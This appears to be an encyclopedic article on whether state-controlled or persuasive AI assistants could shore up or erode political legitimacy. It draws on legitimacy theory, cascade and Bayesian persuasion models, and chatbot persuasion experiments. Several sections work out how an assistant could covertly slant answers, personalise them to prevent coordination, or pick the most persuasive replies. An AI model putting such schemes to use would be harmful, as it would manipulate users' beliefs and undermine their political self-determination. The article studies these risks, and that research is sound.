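# Persuasive AI assistants and the stability of political legitimacy

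## Political legitimacy, AI assistants and how persuasion is measured

Political legitimacy is the right of a government to rule. The term also refers to the belief among a country's people that their government has this right, and a government can have either without the other. The belief interests political scientists because people who hold it tend to obey laws and ignore calls to revolt without constant policing.

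An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that people use for information, advice and everyday tasks. Examples include ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. People ask these assistants political questions, and the answers can lean one way or another. Whether such answers can change a whole population's belief in its government is an empirical question. It matters most for state-controlled assistants, whose answers a state can set through ownership, law or licensing.

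### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes between normative and descriptive concepts of legitimacy. Under the normative concept, a government must meet some standard to have the right to rule. For John Locke the standard was chiefly the consent of the governed, and for John Rawls it was whether the state could justify its use of force. On accounts like these, successful propaganda does not by itself give a government the right to rule.

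The descriptive concept of legitimacy comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), who asked in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* why people obey commands. He listed habit, personal advantage, emotional ties and ideals, but thought that even together these were too unreliable a basis for authority, which normally also needed a belief in its legitimacy. People might hold that belief because officials came to power under lawful rules, because tradition had made the order sacred, or because they were devoted to an exceptional leader. Perceived legitimacy is citizens' belief that a government has the right to rule, whether or not it does.

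Weber noted that people may obey a ruler without believing his rule is legitimate. Some fake loyalty because it benefits them, and others submit because they are weak and see no alternative. A ruler can even drop the pretence of legitimacy if his staff share his interests and his subjects are helpless, although how he justifies himself to his staff still matters.

The British political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only belief, the powerful could manufacture it, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor public relations. He held that power is legitimate when people can justify it by their own standards, which is different from believing it to be legitimate. For example, he argued that the British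 electoral system was losing legitimacy because its results had drifted away from the shares of votes cast, in a country that believes in representation. This could happen without any change in people's beliefs, and the weakness existed before anyone exploited it.

Beetham therefore asked whether rulers gained and used power according to established rules, whether rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and whether the ruled have shown consent through an act their society recognises, such as voting or swearing allegiance. The evidence on all three questions is public. He thought researchers should judge legitimacy from that evidence rather than from surveys of whether people think their government is legitimate.

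Experiments on persuasion still mostly measure people's reported attitudes, since researchers can give them a questionnaire before and after a conversation. Beetham's objection is still useful for interpreting the results. An assistant cannot make an illegal seizure of power legal. It could change what people believe about the facts (whether officials counted the votes honestly, for example) or the standards by which they judge those facts, and either change would affect whether the rules of power look justified. It could also just make people feel slightly warmer towards their leaders when they fill in the questionnaire, which would matter much less.

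### What else holds a regime up

A regime is the set of rules and groups that govern a country, and it can outlast any one leader. Belief in its legitimacy is only one of the things that keep it in power. *The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) attributes the survival of autocracies to legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation, the process of gaining support, is aimed at ordinary citizens, who might otherwise rise up. Repression, the use or threat of physical sanctions, is aimed at the opposition, which might organise an uprising. Co-optation ties powerful people, especially in the army and business, to the rulers and helps prevent a split within the elite. Its tools include seats in parliament, party posts and corruption.

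Gerschewski also distinguishes specific from diffuse support. A government earns specific support by delivering growth, order and services. Diffuse support attaches to what the regime is or represents, and it can come from ideology, religion, nationalism, a leader's charisma or a foreign threat. He traces the collapse of East Germany to a growing gap between official claims and what citizens saw around them. That suggests a limit on any persuader, because users can check a flattering answer about living standards against their own payslips. Diffuse support is probably easier to influence, because people have fewer ways to check the claims behind it in daily life.

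Gerschewski argued that the pillars strengthen one another, but that one can also temporarily make up for weakness in another. A government that the public no longer considers legitimate may survive as long as the police obey and the generals stay loyal. He also conceded that the evidence that legitimation causes stability was still anecdotal when he wrote.

### How an assistant acquires a political line

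A political line can enter an assistant's answers through the text the model learns from, later training, the operator's instructions, or the documents the assistant looks up while answering.

Training starts with trillions of words, mostly from the web. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political stances in such text with those of three families of models trained on it. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models' political lean was usually present before any later training. The study did not change the data to see whether the models' stances changed too, so it does not prove that the data caused them. Eight issues are also few for estimating a correlation, and the result for one of the models, Pythia, could have been chance.

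A government can add to the web text that AI developers train on by publishing a lot. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in two large collections of this kind of text. Such articles made up only about 0.2 percent of English pages in 2025, but the share is higher in languages with little else online, such as Uyghur (17.8 percent) and Belarusian (7.8 percent). These figures do not measure any one government's share, because they include independent public broadcasters, and even the "controlled" category includes both the American-funded Radio Free Asia and China's Xinhua. Controlled outlets rose from 39 percent of English state media pages in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last part of that rise came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, not from a surge of propaganda.

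Developers can also filter the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, defends removing Russian state propaganda, arguing that Russian law suppresses rival views and so the Russian-language web over-represents the official view on some topics. The argument is reasonable, but the filtering is also a political choice about what a model will learn.

Post-training is the later stage, in which developers shape how a model answers and what it refuses. They train it on example conversations to imitate, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the one model family whose post-training data Ceron and colleagues could examine, these data held less political material than the web text but leaned further to one side. A developer who wanted an assistant to follow a party line could write it into those examples, and outsiders would have trouble proving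 it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations. The content of the answers had changed, and so had the kinds of user who got an answer. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this, and researchers can no longer query the older version.

The company running an AI assistant (the operator) places instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that these instructions take precedence over whatever the user types and that most companies keep them secret. Operators can also change them easily. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Three days later, xAI added a similar permission back. On 15 July, it added an instruction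 that answers must come from Grok's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The public can follow these edits because xAI posts the prompts online.

Finally, many assistants search the web before they reply, so whoever chooses the sources influences the answer. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) used a single OpenAI model as a left-leaning fact-checker for some people and a right-leaning one for others. The experimenters did this without retraining the model, by restricting its searches to news sites on one side of politics and wording the system prompt to match.

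These methods require different amounts of state power. Retraining takes some money and a cooperative developer, while editing a prompt takes minutes and requires only the operator's cooperation. A government with no influence over either can still publish large numbers of its own articles online and wait for them to affect assistants' answers.

### How an assistant differs from a broadcast

Much of the evidence on state persuasion comes from radio and television, and it does not apply directly to AI assistants. Viewers of the evening news know that their neighbours saw it too. A conversation with an assistant is private, so it reveals little about what other people have heard or think. Privacy may encourage citizens to ask risky questions, though perhaps not if they suspect that the operator keeps records.

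An assistant can also respond to the particular doubt a user raises, whereas a broadcaster has to guess what doubts its audience has. It may adapt to the user's politics as well, though the evidence is mixed. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, after receiving statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, gave different answers to unrelated questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested whether a user's identity on abortion affected the answers on gun control, and found such an effect only in Grok. Where tailoring occurs, it could work against a government that wants a single message, because an assistant that agrees with each user will agree with dissidents too.

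The user also starts the exchange. A ministry can broadcast a speech on every channel, but it cannot make people ask their assistant about the constitution. Most of its influence would have to come through answers to questions that people already had, so it is important to distinguish overt persuasion, in which the assistant openly argues for a position, from covert slant, in which its ordinary answers favor a position and nobody tells the user. An experiment on one is weak evidence about the other.

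### From a conversation to a regime's response

For assistants to strengthen or weaken a regime, several things must happen in turn. People must discuss politics with the assistant, and their beliefs must change and stay changed after the conversation. They must then act on those beliefs by voting, complaining, joining a protest or staying away from one. Others must learn of the change in beliefs, because few people will take a risk alone. The regime then responds with concessions, arrests or new controls on the assistant.

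Laboratory studies provide the strongest evidence on the middle of this chain, changes in belief. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) draws on an older distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and identifies receiving as the bottleneck. Chatbots could persuade people, but campaigns had no easy way to get large numbers of voters to talk to one. A state-controlled assistant that people already use for homework and recipes would ease that problem, though politics would still have to come up in conversation.

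The step at which others learn of the change is harder to study. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* describes an experiment in which people watched video clips about a law. Its analysis suggests that the clips affected people's willingness to give feedback largely by changing their beliefs about what others thought. Part of that analysis is not experimental, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a private conversation may need to change what a user believes others think, as well as the user's own opinion, before it has any visible effect.

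### Measuring a change in belief

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to two groups. The treatment group spends ten minutes talking with an assistant that defends the government, and the control group spends ten minutes talking with the same assistant about cooking. Everyone then rates, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the government has the right to rule. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the researchers haven't thought of, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation. Without a control group, the researchers could mistake the effect of a week of good economic news for the effect of the assistant.

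Suppose the control group averages 50 and the treatment group 54. The effect is 4 percentage points (pp) on the scale. Researchers also use percentage points for the share of people who give a certain answer, so a rise from 56 to 60 people in a hundred saying "yes" is also 4 pp, but the two measures are not interchangeable. A standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of answers within a group. If it is 25 points here, the effect is 4 ÷ 25 = 0.16 SD, which can be compared with the result of a study that used a seven-point scale. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error for the effect is about 2 points either way. The average doesn't show how the change was distributed. Everyone may have shifted by 4 points, or one person in ten may have shifted by 40.

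In the same invented example, the 4-point effect shrinks outside the laboratory. If 40 percent of adults use the assistant, a quarter of those discuss politics with it, and half of the effect lasts a month, the national average after that month has moved by 4 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. Repeated conversations could add to that. Even a small average shift could matter a great deal if the people who moved were mostly army officers.

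All of this depends on people answering honestly. Gerschewski points out that survey data from autocracies is often missing, and where it exists it suffers from preference falsification, in which people publicly express political views they do not privately hold. Protest counts are also ambiguous, because an absence of protest may reflect either contentment or fear.

The standard remedy for preference falsification is the list experiment. Researchers give one random group three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, then about 60 percent of people support the government, and no individual has had to say whether they do. If 90 percent say they support it when asked directly, the gap of 30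 percentage points is an estimate of the falsification.

The method reveals what people think of the sensitive statement if they agree with all four statements or with none, so researchers choose harmless items that few people would all accept or all reject. People who believe the state is watching their screen may not trust the method to hide their answers. The estimates are also imprecise. With 1,000 people per group, a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way would be typical.

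Random assignment does not remove the problem either. If fear inflates the ratings in both groups equally, it does not affect the difference between them. But a conversation in which an assistant freely criticises the government might persuade some users only that criticism is safe. Their ratings would then fall because they were more willing to report views they already held, and researchers would mistake this for a change of belief.

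## Theories of how information keeps a government in power or brings it down

Preference falsification makes surveys hard to trust, and it may also explain why revolutions so often surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran lost power, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) collects these misjudgements and argues that people who come to dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A widely hated regime can therefore look unshakeable until a minor event brings the opposition into the open.

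Economists and political scientists have built several formal models of how information affects a regime's survival. The models differ over whether survival depends on citizens' beliefs about the ruler, about other citizens, or about the state's capacity to punish. An AI assistant might change one of these beliefs without changing the others.

### Thresholds and hidden opposition

Kuran applied his theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), which contains an example with ten people. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already oppose the government openly before that person will too. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10 percent. It stays there because everyone else has a threshold of at least 20 percent.

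Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins the opposition, bringing it to 20 percent, which is enough for the third person to join. That brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten have joined, all but the person with a threshold of 100.

In another society, the third person's threshold is 30 instead of 20, and everything else is the same. The second person has the same encounter and joins, but the opposition stops at 20 percent because nobody else is willing to join at that level. Before the encounter, an observer would have seen 10 percent in opposition in both societies, and the average thresholds were almost identical (47 and 48).

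Later work on threshold models generalizes this point. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) shows that a cascade has to pass through every intermediate stage, so you cannot predict one just by counting the people with low thresholds. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) compares two groups of ten with the same average threshold. Everybody eventually joins in one group, but the process stalls at five in the other, a difference that an opinion poll reporting only the average would not show.

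Unlike a rude official, an assistant talks to a large part of the population at once. If a critical assistant lowered everyone's threshold by 10 points, both of Kuran's societies would tip over completely, because the shift would close the gap that protected the second one. A state-controlled assistant could do the reverse without converting many people. In the first society, raising the third person's threshold from 20 to 30 would stop the revolution at two people, but the state doesn't know who that third person is.

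Where do thresholds come from? In the 1989 model, each person has a private preference x, between 0 (the government's position) and 1 (the opposition's), and expects a share S of the population to oppose the government openly. Siding with the opposition gives her F(S), the social rewards of belonging to a movement of that size, plus N(x), the satisfaction of being honest about her views. Siding with the government gives her f(1 − S) + N(1 − x). She therefore changes sides when

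F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

In the simplest case, each of these terms rises one for one with the number in its brackets, so the condition reduces to S > 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 will then join the opposition once she expects more than 20 percent of people to be in it.

An assistant could change x in the formula by changing her opinion of the government, or S by changing her estimate of how many others are opposed. Changing S alone can be enough to start a cascade. In Kuran's first society, the cascade would also have begun if the second and third people had merely come to believe that 20 percent were already in opposition.

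The formula also suggests that repression weakens the effect of changes in private opinion. If the rewards and punishments from the two sides count twice as much as honesty, a one-point change in private opinion moves the threshold by only half a point. Kuran also weights people by their influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital matters more than a peasant in a remote region.

In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) objects that before an uprising nobody can tell whether citizens are content or hiding their opposition, which makes cascade theories easy to apply to any revolution after the fact. List experiments weaken this objection because they can reveal hidden opposition in advance. However, they estimate how many people support the government, not how many others each person would need to see in the street before joining a protest.

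Slee also questions the assumption that protesters are safer in larger crowds. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew, because a government that can ignore a small protest may feel it has to crush a large one. Expecting a large crowd may also keep people at home. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, a field experiment in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues (2019) told students how many of their peers planned to join an annual pro-democracy march. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. This was one peaceful march in a city where marching was then legal, and people may behave differently when a regime is about to fall. Still, an assistant that truthfully reported widespread discontent could shrink a protest.

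### How far a rational citizen will move

Kuran took private preferences as given. The theory of Bayesian persuasion describes how someone who controls information can change another person's beliefs, even when that person is fully rational and knows what the persuader is doing. It is named after Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge, but its numbers work equally well for a ruler and his citizens.

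Suppose citizens support a ruler if they think there is at least a 50% chance that he is competent, and they initially put that chance at 30%. The ruler wants their support whether or not he is competent, and he can choose how a state-controlled assistant will answer questions about his record. How often can he win their support?

Rational people cannot expect new information to move their beliefs in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed their beliefs. Their belief after hearing the assistant, averaged over everything it might have told them, must therefore still equal 0.3. That belief is at least 0.5 when they end up backing the ruler and at least 0 otherwise. If q is the probability that they end up backing the ruler, then 0.3 ≥ 0.5 × q, so q is at most 0.6.

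The ruler can reach that limit. Suppose 30 of 100 possible rulers are competent. The assistant praises all 30, plus 30 of the 70 incompetent ones chosen at random, and criticises the other 40. Anyone who hears praise knows there is a 50 percent chance that the ruler is competent, which is just enough to win their support. Anyone who hears criticism knows that the ruler is incompetent. The ruler therefore gets support 60 percent of the time, even though everyone knows that only 30 percent of rulers deserve it. A completely honest assistant would get him support 30 percent of the time, and one that always praised him would get him none, because its praise would carry no information.

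On this theory, then, a state-controlled assistant serves the ruler best if it sometimes criticises the state. The theory also suggests that a popular ruler should keep his assistant off politics. If citizens start at 0.6, they already support him, and any information that could change their minds is a risk. A ruler whose assistant refuses to discuss politics might just as easily be confident of his support as afraid of losing it.

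The 60 percent limit applies when everyone hears the same answer. An assistant that gives different people different answers can keep rulers in power more often than that. Suppose a ruler survives if half the citizens back him. The assistant praises the 30 competent rulers to everybody. For 60 of the 70 incompetent rulers, it praises the ruler to a random half of its users and criticises him to the rest, and it criticises the last 10 to everybody. A user still hears praise in 60 cases out of 100, and the ruler is still competent in half of those, so she still backs him when she hears it. But the ruler now survives in 90 cases out of 100. The scheme fails if users compare answers, because only incompetent rulers receive mixed reviews, so two users who had been told different things would know that their ruler was incompetent.

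#### Whether an answering policy is a commitment

These results depend on the strong assumption that citizens know the rule that produces the answers and that the ruler cannot depart from it when the answer is inconvenient. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is roughly true. Drug companies have to register clinical trials before starting them, and American prosecutors must by law disclose evidence that helps the accused.

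A fixed answering policy is a bit like this kind of commitment, because the same model handles millions of conversations without an official deciding each answer, and retraining it takes time. But users can't see the policy, and the operator can change the system prompt in minutes, as xAI did with Grok. The ruler also probably knows how competent he is when he chooses the policy, so an incompetent ruler would choose constant praise. Rational citizens would expect that and ignore the praise, and he would gain nothing. To get the benefits of commitment, a government would have to let outsiders inspect the assistant and then leave it alone when its answers became embarrassing, which few governments that want to control an assistant would accept.

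Partial commitment may be enough, though. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that sometimes follow an official procedure and sometimes carry whatever message the leader wants, when the audience cannot tell which kind it is reading. In the example of the 100 rulers, if the government overrides the assistant 20 percent of the time and orders praise, 14 of the 70 incompetent rulers get undeserved praise that way. The official policy can compensate by praising only 16 of the other 56, which keeps the total at 30 and the ruler's support at 60 percent. But once overrides exceed about 43 percent, they alone produce more than 30 cases of undeserved praise. Citizens who hear praise then put the chance of competence below 0.5, and support falls to zero. An assistant's credibility could therefore survive a fair amount of known interference and then collapse.

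The ruler's plan also requires him to know what citizens believe at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) analyses a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. Even a small error matters, because the optimal policy raises citizens' belief only just enough for them to back the ruler. If they start at 0.28, a policy designed for 0.3 brings them to only about 0.48 when they hear praise, and none of them back him. Preference falsification makes such mistakes likely, and a ruler surrounded by flattering answers may have no idea what the public thinks. Records of what people ask an assistant could help him, provided people ask candidly.

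Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating, with or without commitment, would serve the ruler better than their solution. But they assume that people are rational and understand the speaker's strategy, as Little (2023) does throughout his overview of formal models of persuasion. Their limit does not apply to people who take an assistant's praise of the ruler at face value. If everyone did, constant praise would win the ruler support 100 percent of the time. Experiments are needed to test whether users discount answers from an assistant they know the state controls.

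### Rulers who survive by seeming competent

In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman (2015) argued that many modern dictators stay in power mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, and only secondarily through force or ideology. In their model, citizens cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from their own living standards, state propaganda and what an informed minority tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the ruler is incompetent, they try to overthrow him.

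The informed minority already knows the truth, so an incompetent ruler has to silence its members by censoring their outlets or buying them off with jobs and favours. These are substitutes, since a journalist who has been bought off doesn't need to be censored, but both make propaganda more effective by silencing people who would contradict it. The ruler can also pay for police. He has to fund all of this by raising taxes, which lowers the living standards by which citizens judge him. Guriev and Treisman found that an incompetent dictator can survive this way as long as economic shocks are not too large.

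An independent assistant would enlarge the informed minority, which would make it harder for the ruler to stay in power. Someone who can ask why prices have doubled, and what the central bank did about it, may reach a judgement that used to require an economist. The ruler can't buy off all of these people. A state-controlled assistant would make it easier for him to stay in power, because he would need the cooperation of a few developers instead of thousands of journalists and could raise less tax to pay for it. If people also stopped visiting news sites because the assistant summarised the news for them, the remaining independent journalists would lose their audience without anyone closing them down.

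Falling living standards would remain a problem for the ruler, but citizens can't easily see what caused the fall. Suppose a citizen thinks her ruler is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that recessions happen in 20 percent of years under competent rulers and 60 percent under incompetent ones. After a recession, she should put the probability that her ruler is competent at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If an assistant convinces her that foreign sanctions would have caused this recession under any ruler, she still knows she is poorer, but her estimate stays at 0.5 because the recession is no longer evidence that her ruler is incompetent.

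An AI assistant may persuade a citizen that sanctions caused her country's problems, but her follow-up questions could undo this. She may ask why a neighbouring country under the same sanctions is doing well, and the assistant would need a reply.

### What people think and what they think others think

Coordination models start from the difficulty of organising a revolt, which Guriev and Treisman's model mostly leaves out. In these models, a person who is certain her ruler is incompetent may still stay at home because she expects others to.

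Suppose that joining a successful protest is worth 10 to a citizen and that she loses 5 by joining a failed one. She should join if she thinks the probability of success is at least 5 ÷ (10 + 5), or one third. She currently puts it at 10 percent. An assistant then convinces her that the government is far more corrupt than she had thought, and success is now worth 12 to her. The probability she needs drops to 5 ÷ 17, about 29 percent, but she still puts the probability of success at 10 percent, so she stays at home. If the assistant had the same conversation with every adult in the country, and nobody knew about the others' conversations, they would all stay at home.

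Suppose the same revelations come out on live television. She learns no more about corruption than the assistant would have told her, but she knows that her neighbours were watching and that they know she was too, so the revelations are now common knowledge. She might now put the chance of success at 50 percent, and she goes.

A ruler who fears protest may therefore be in more danger when people change their minds about what others think of him than when they change their own opinion of him. This would explain why some censors allow some criticism but suppress anything that could help people act together. Some AI models' refusals follow the same pattern.

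Conversations with an assistant can still show people what others think or have heard. Users can post screenshots, and the assistant can quote an opinion poll or describe a demonstration in another city. If everyone knows that the whole country uses the same assistant and that it answers everyone alike, a user who hears it call an election fraudulent can infer that millions of others have heard the same. Personalised answers would weaken that inference, so a regime that wanted to prevent common knowledge would have some reason to prefer an assistant that adapts to each user, even if it told some dissidents what they wanted to hear.

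Violence can supply public information that a chat lacks. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to change the public's beliefs about how widespread anti-government feeling is. The model has more than one equilibrium, or pattern of behaviour that sustains itself once people expect it. A revolution may happen in one equilibrium but certainly will not in another. The same population with the same grievances could be in either, and an outsider may not be able to tell which.

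Chris Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013) added a government that distorts the information people use to coordinate. The regime falls if a large enough share of citizens attack it to overcome its strength. Citizens can't observe that strength directly, but each receives a private, imperfect signal of it. The regime can secretly pay to make itself look stronger in every signal. Citizens know that it does this, but they can't fully correct for it because they don't know how much any particular regime has distorted the signals.

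Edmond found that better information can help or hurt the regime, depending on why it is better. If the number of sources stays the same and each becomes precise enough, the regime is harder to overthrow, because people rely heavily on a precise source and a small hidden distortion in it has a large effect on them. If information improves because there are more sources, the regime has to spend resources distorting each one, and it becomes easier to overthrow. This doesn't hold when control has strong economies of scale, so that distorting ten sources takes few more resources than distorting one.

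This result implies that an assistant that gave mostly accurate political answers, with a slight lean towards making the regime look secure, would be more useful to a dictator than one that crudely repeated the government's line. Competition between assistants should protect citizens, but only if the government has to corrupt each one separately. A licensing law that applied to every assistant would remove much of that protection, and so would a market in which they all ran on the same few models.

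### Propaganda as a show of strength

In the theories described so far, propaganda helps a government only if somebody believes at least part of it, but much real propaganda seems too crude for that. Haifeng Huang (2015), in *Propaganda as Signaling*, argued that belief may not be the aim. A government that can fill every classroom and television channel with the same tedious message shows that it has the money and organisation to control society. Citizens who find the message ridiculous may still conclude that resistance is hopeless.

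Huang tested this in a survey of Chinese university students. Those with more exposure to the state's political education were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at maintaining social control and were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang did not assign students to receive different amounts of this education, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Still, the pattern fits the theory better than it fits the view that propaganda works by winning people over.

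A show of strength is convincing only if it would cost a weak government more than it is worth. If looking strong is worth 10 to any government, and a nationwide propaganda campaign costs a strong government 4 and a weak one 15, only the strong government will run the campaign, and citizens can infer that it is strong. If AI cuts both costs to a fifth, to 0.8 and 3, weak governments will run the campaign too, and citizens can no longer use it to tell which governments are strong. Cheap automated propaganda may therefore be a poor way to intimidate people, however persuasive its arguments are.

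A weak state would still struggle to force every foreign developer to comply with the party line, or to replace their products with a national assistant that all schools and offices must use. On Huang's theory, a government that did either could deter protest even if nobody believed the assistant. But people would have to notice the government's influence, because a user who doesn't know that the government has shaped an answer learns nothing from it about the government's power. At least within any one conversation, a regime would have to choose between persuading people covertly and displaying its power.

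A questionnaire about trust in government would miss this effect, or even record a fall in trust while the regime became safer. To detect it, researchers have to ask people how strong they think the government is and whether they expect others to resist it.

### The size of the effects

These models alone cannot establish how large an effect an assistant would have. Their predictions depend on quantities that researchers would have to measure, and sometimes a small difference in one of them determines the predicted outcome.

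Thresholds illustrate the problem. Suppose the thresholds in a large population follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent, a case the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied in 1978 in the work that Kuran later drew on. Open opposition settles at the lowest level S at which exactly S percent of people have thresholds of S or less. The table shows that level for three spreads of the curve, and how far the average threshold would have to fall for opposition to reach nearly 100 percent.

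| Spread of thresholds (SD) | Open opposition at first | Fall in average threshold needed for a full cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 4 percent | 0.3 points |
| 10 points | 1 percent | 3.6 points |
| 8 points | under 1 percent | 7.0 points |

An assistant that lowered everyone's threshold by 4 points would bring down the government in the first two populations and have no visible effect in the third. An assistant whose effect had shrunk to 0.2 points by the time it reached the whole country would fail in all three, but it would succeed if the spread were 12.2 points instead of 12. The spread can even decide the outcome by itself. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) notes that small changes in the distribution can take a population from no adoption to full adoption while average preferences stay the same.

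A real population would not fit a bell curve exactly, and people respond to their friends and colleagues as well as to national totals. It is also uncertain how much a change in opinion would shift thresholds. A 4-point change on a questionnaire might lower someone's threshold by 4 points, or by much less if she has a family and the police are watching. In the Hong Kong experiment, even the direction of the response to expected turnout was the opposite of what threshold models assume.

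Researchers can measure some of the missing numbers, such as how far a conversation moves people's opinions, how long the change lasts, and whether knowing who controls the assistant makes people discount what it tells them. The distribution of thresholds is much harder to measure, because people may not know their own threshold until they reach it. That is partly why *Now out of Never* predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world.

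## Experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade

Most measurements of AI's influence on political opinion come from experiments on overt persuasion. In the largest set, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model, and then rated the policy again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, people moved 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side on average. (Effects on opinion in this section are points on a 0 to 100 scale unless the text says otherwise.)

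About 42,000 people took part in this study. Some later reports give that number, but the abstract that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* gives 76,977 participants, as did their preprint. The larger number is the sum of the participants in three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812), and many people took part in more than one. The supplement to the final paper counts 42,357 unique accounts on Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited participants.

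Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges. Most stayed much longer, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had come for the fee. The results therefore show only how people respond to a political argument once it has their attention, and getting their attention is a separate problem.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Chatbots can achieve much of this effect without a conversation. Participants who only read a 200-word message moved by 6.1 points if GPT-4o had written it and 6.9 points if GPT-4.5 had. Talking to the same models added 2.9 and 3.6 points. The paper puts the advantage of conversation at 41 and 52 percent, although 2.9 points on top of 6.1 is closer to 48 percent. On any of these figures, reading the message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

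The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions. The table shows how much each change added to the effect.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
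| Instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, though the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points that the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A government that wanted a more persuasive assistant would therefore benefit more from influence over post-training than from a bigger model.

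The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Exiled dissidents could run such a model as easily as a ministry could. But training the second model requires conversations in which the change of opinion was measured, and the operator of a national assistant could collect those far more easily than an opposition group.

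The small gain from information about the user is surprising given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. The researchers tried three methods, including training on the user's age, party and stated reasons for their opinion, and none added more than one point. But every chatbot in the study could respond to what the user typed, so the small gain doesn't show that answering a user's objections adds little.

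Finally, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations that should have been most persuasive, given their combination of model, training and instructions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. A chatbot built to be as persuasive as possible might do better still. The separate model that picked the chatbot's replies chose only among drafts written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect choosing among drafts written under different instructions to work better.

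### Advertisements and rival models

A campaign would want to compare a shift of 10 points with the effect of its existing methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a campaign video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, while others talked to a chatbot that argued the same thing. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. An earlier experiment by the same group, with an older Claude model, had found no clear difference between chatbots and advertisements.

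The video advertisement lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The advertisement may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention, and it is much easier to get someone to watch it than to complete the conversation.

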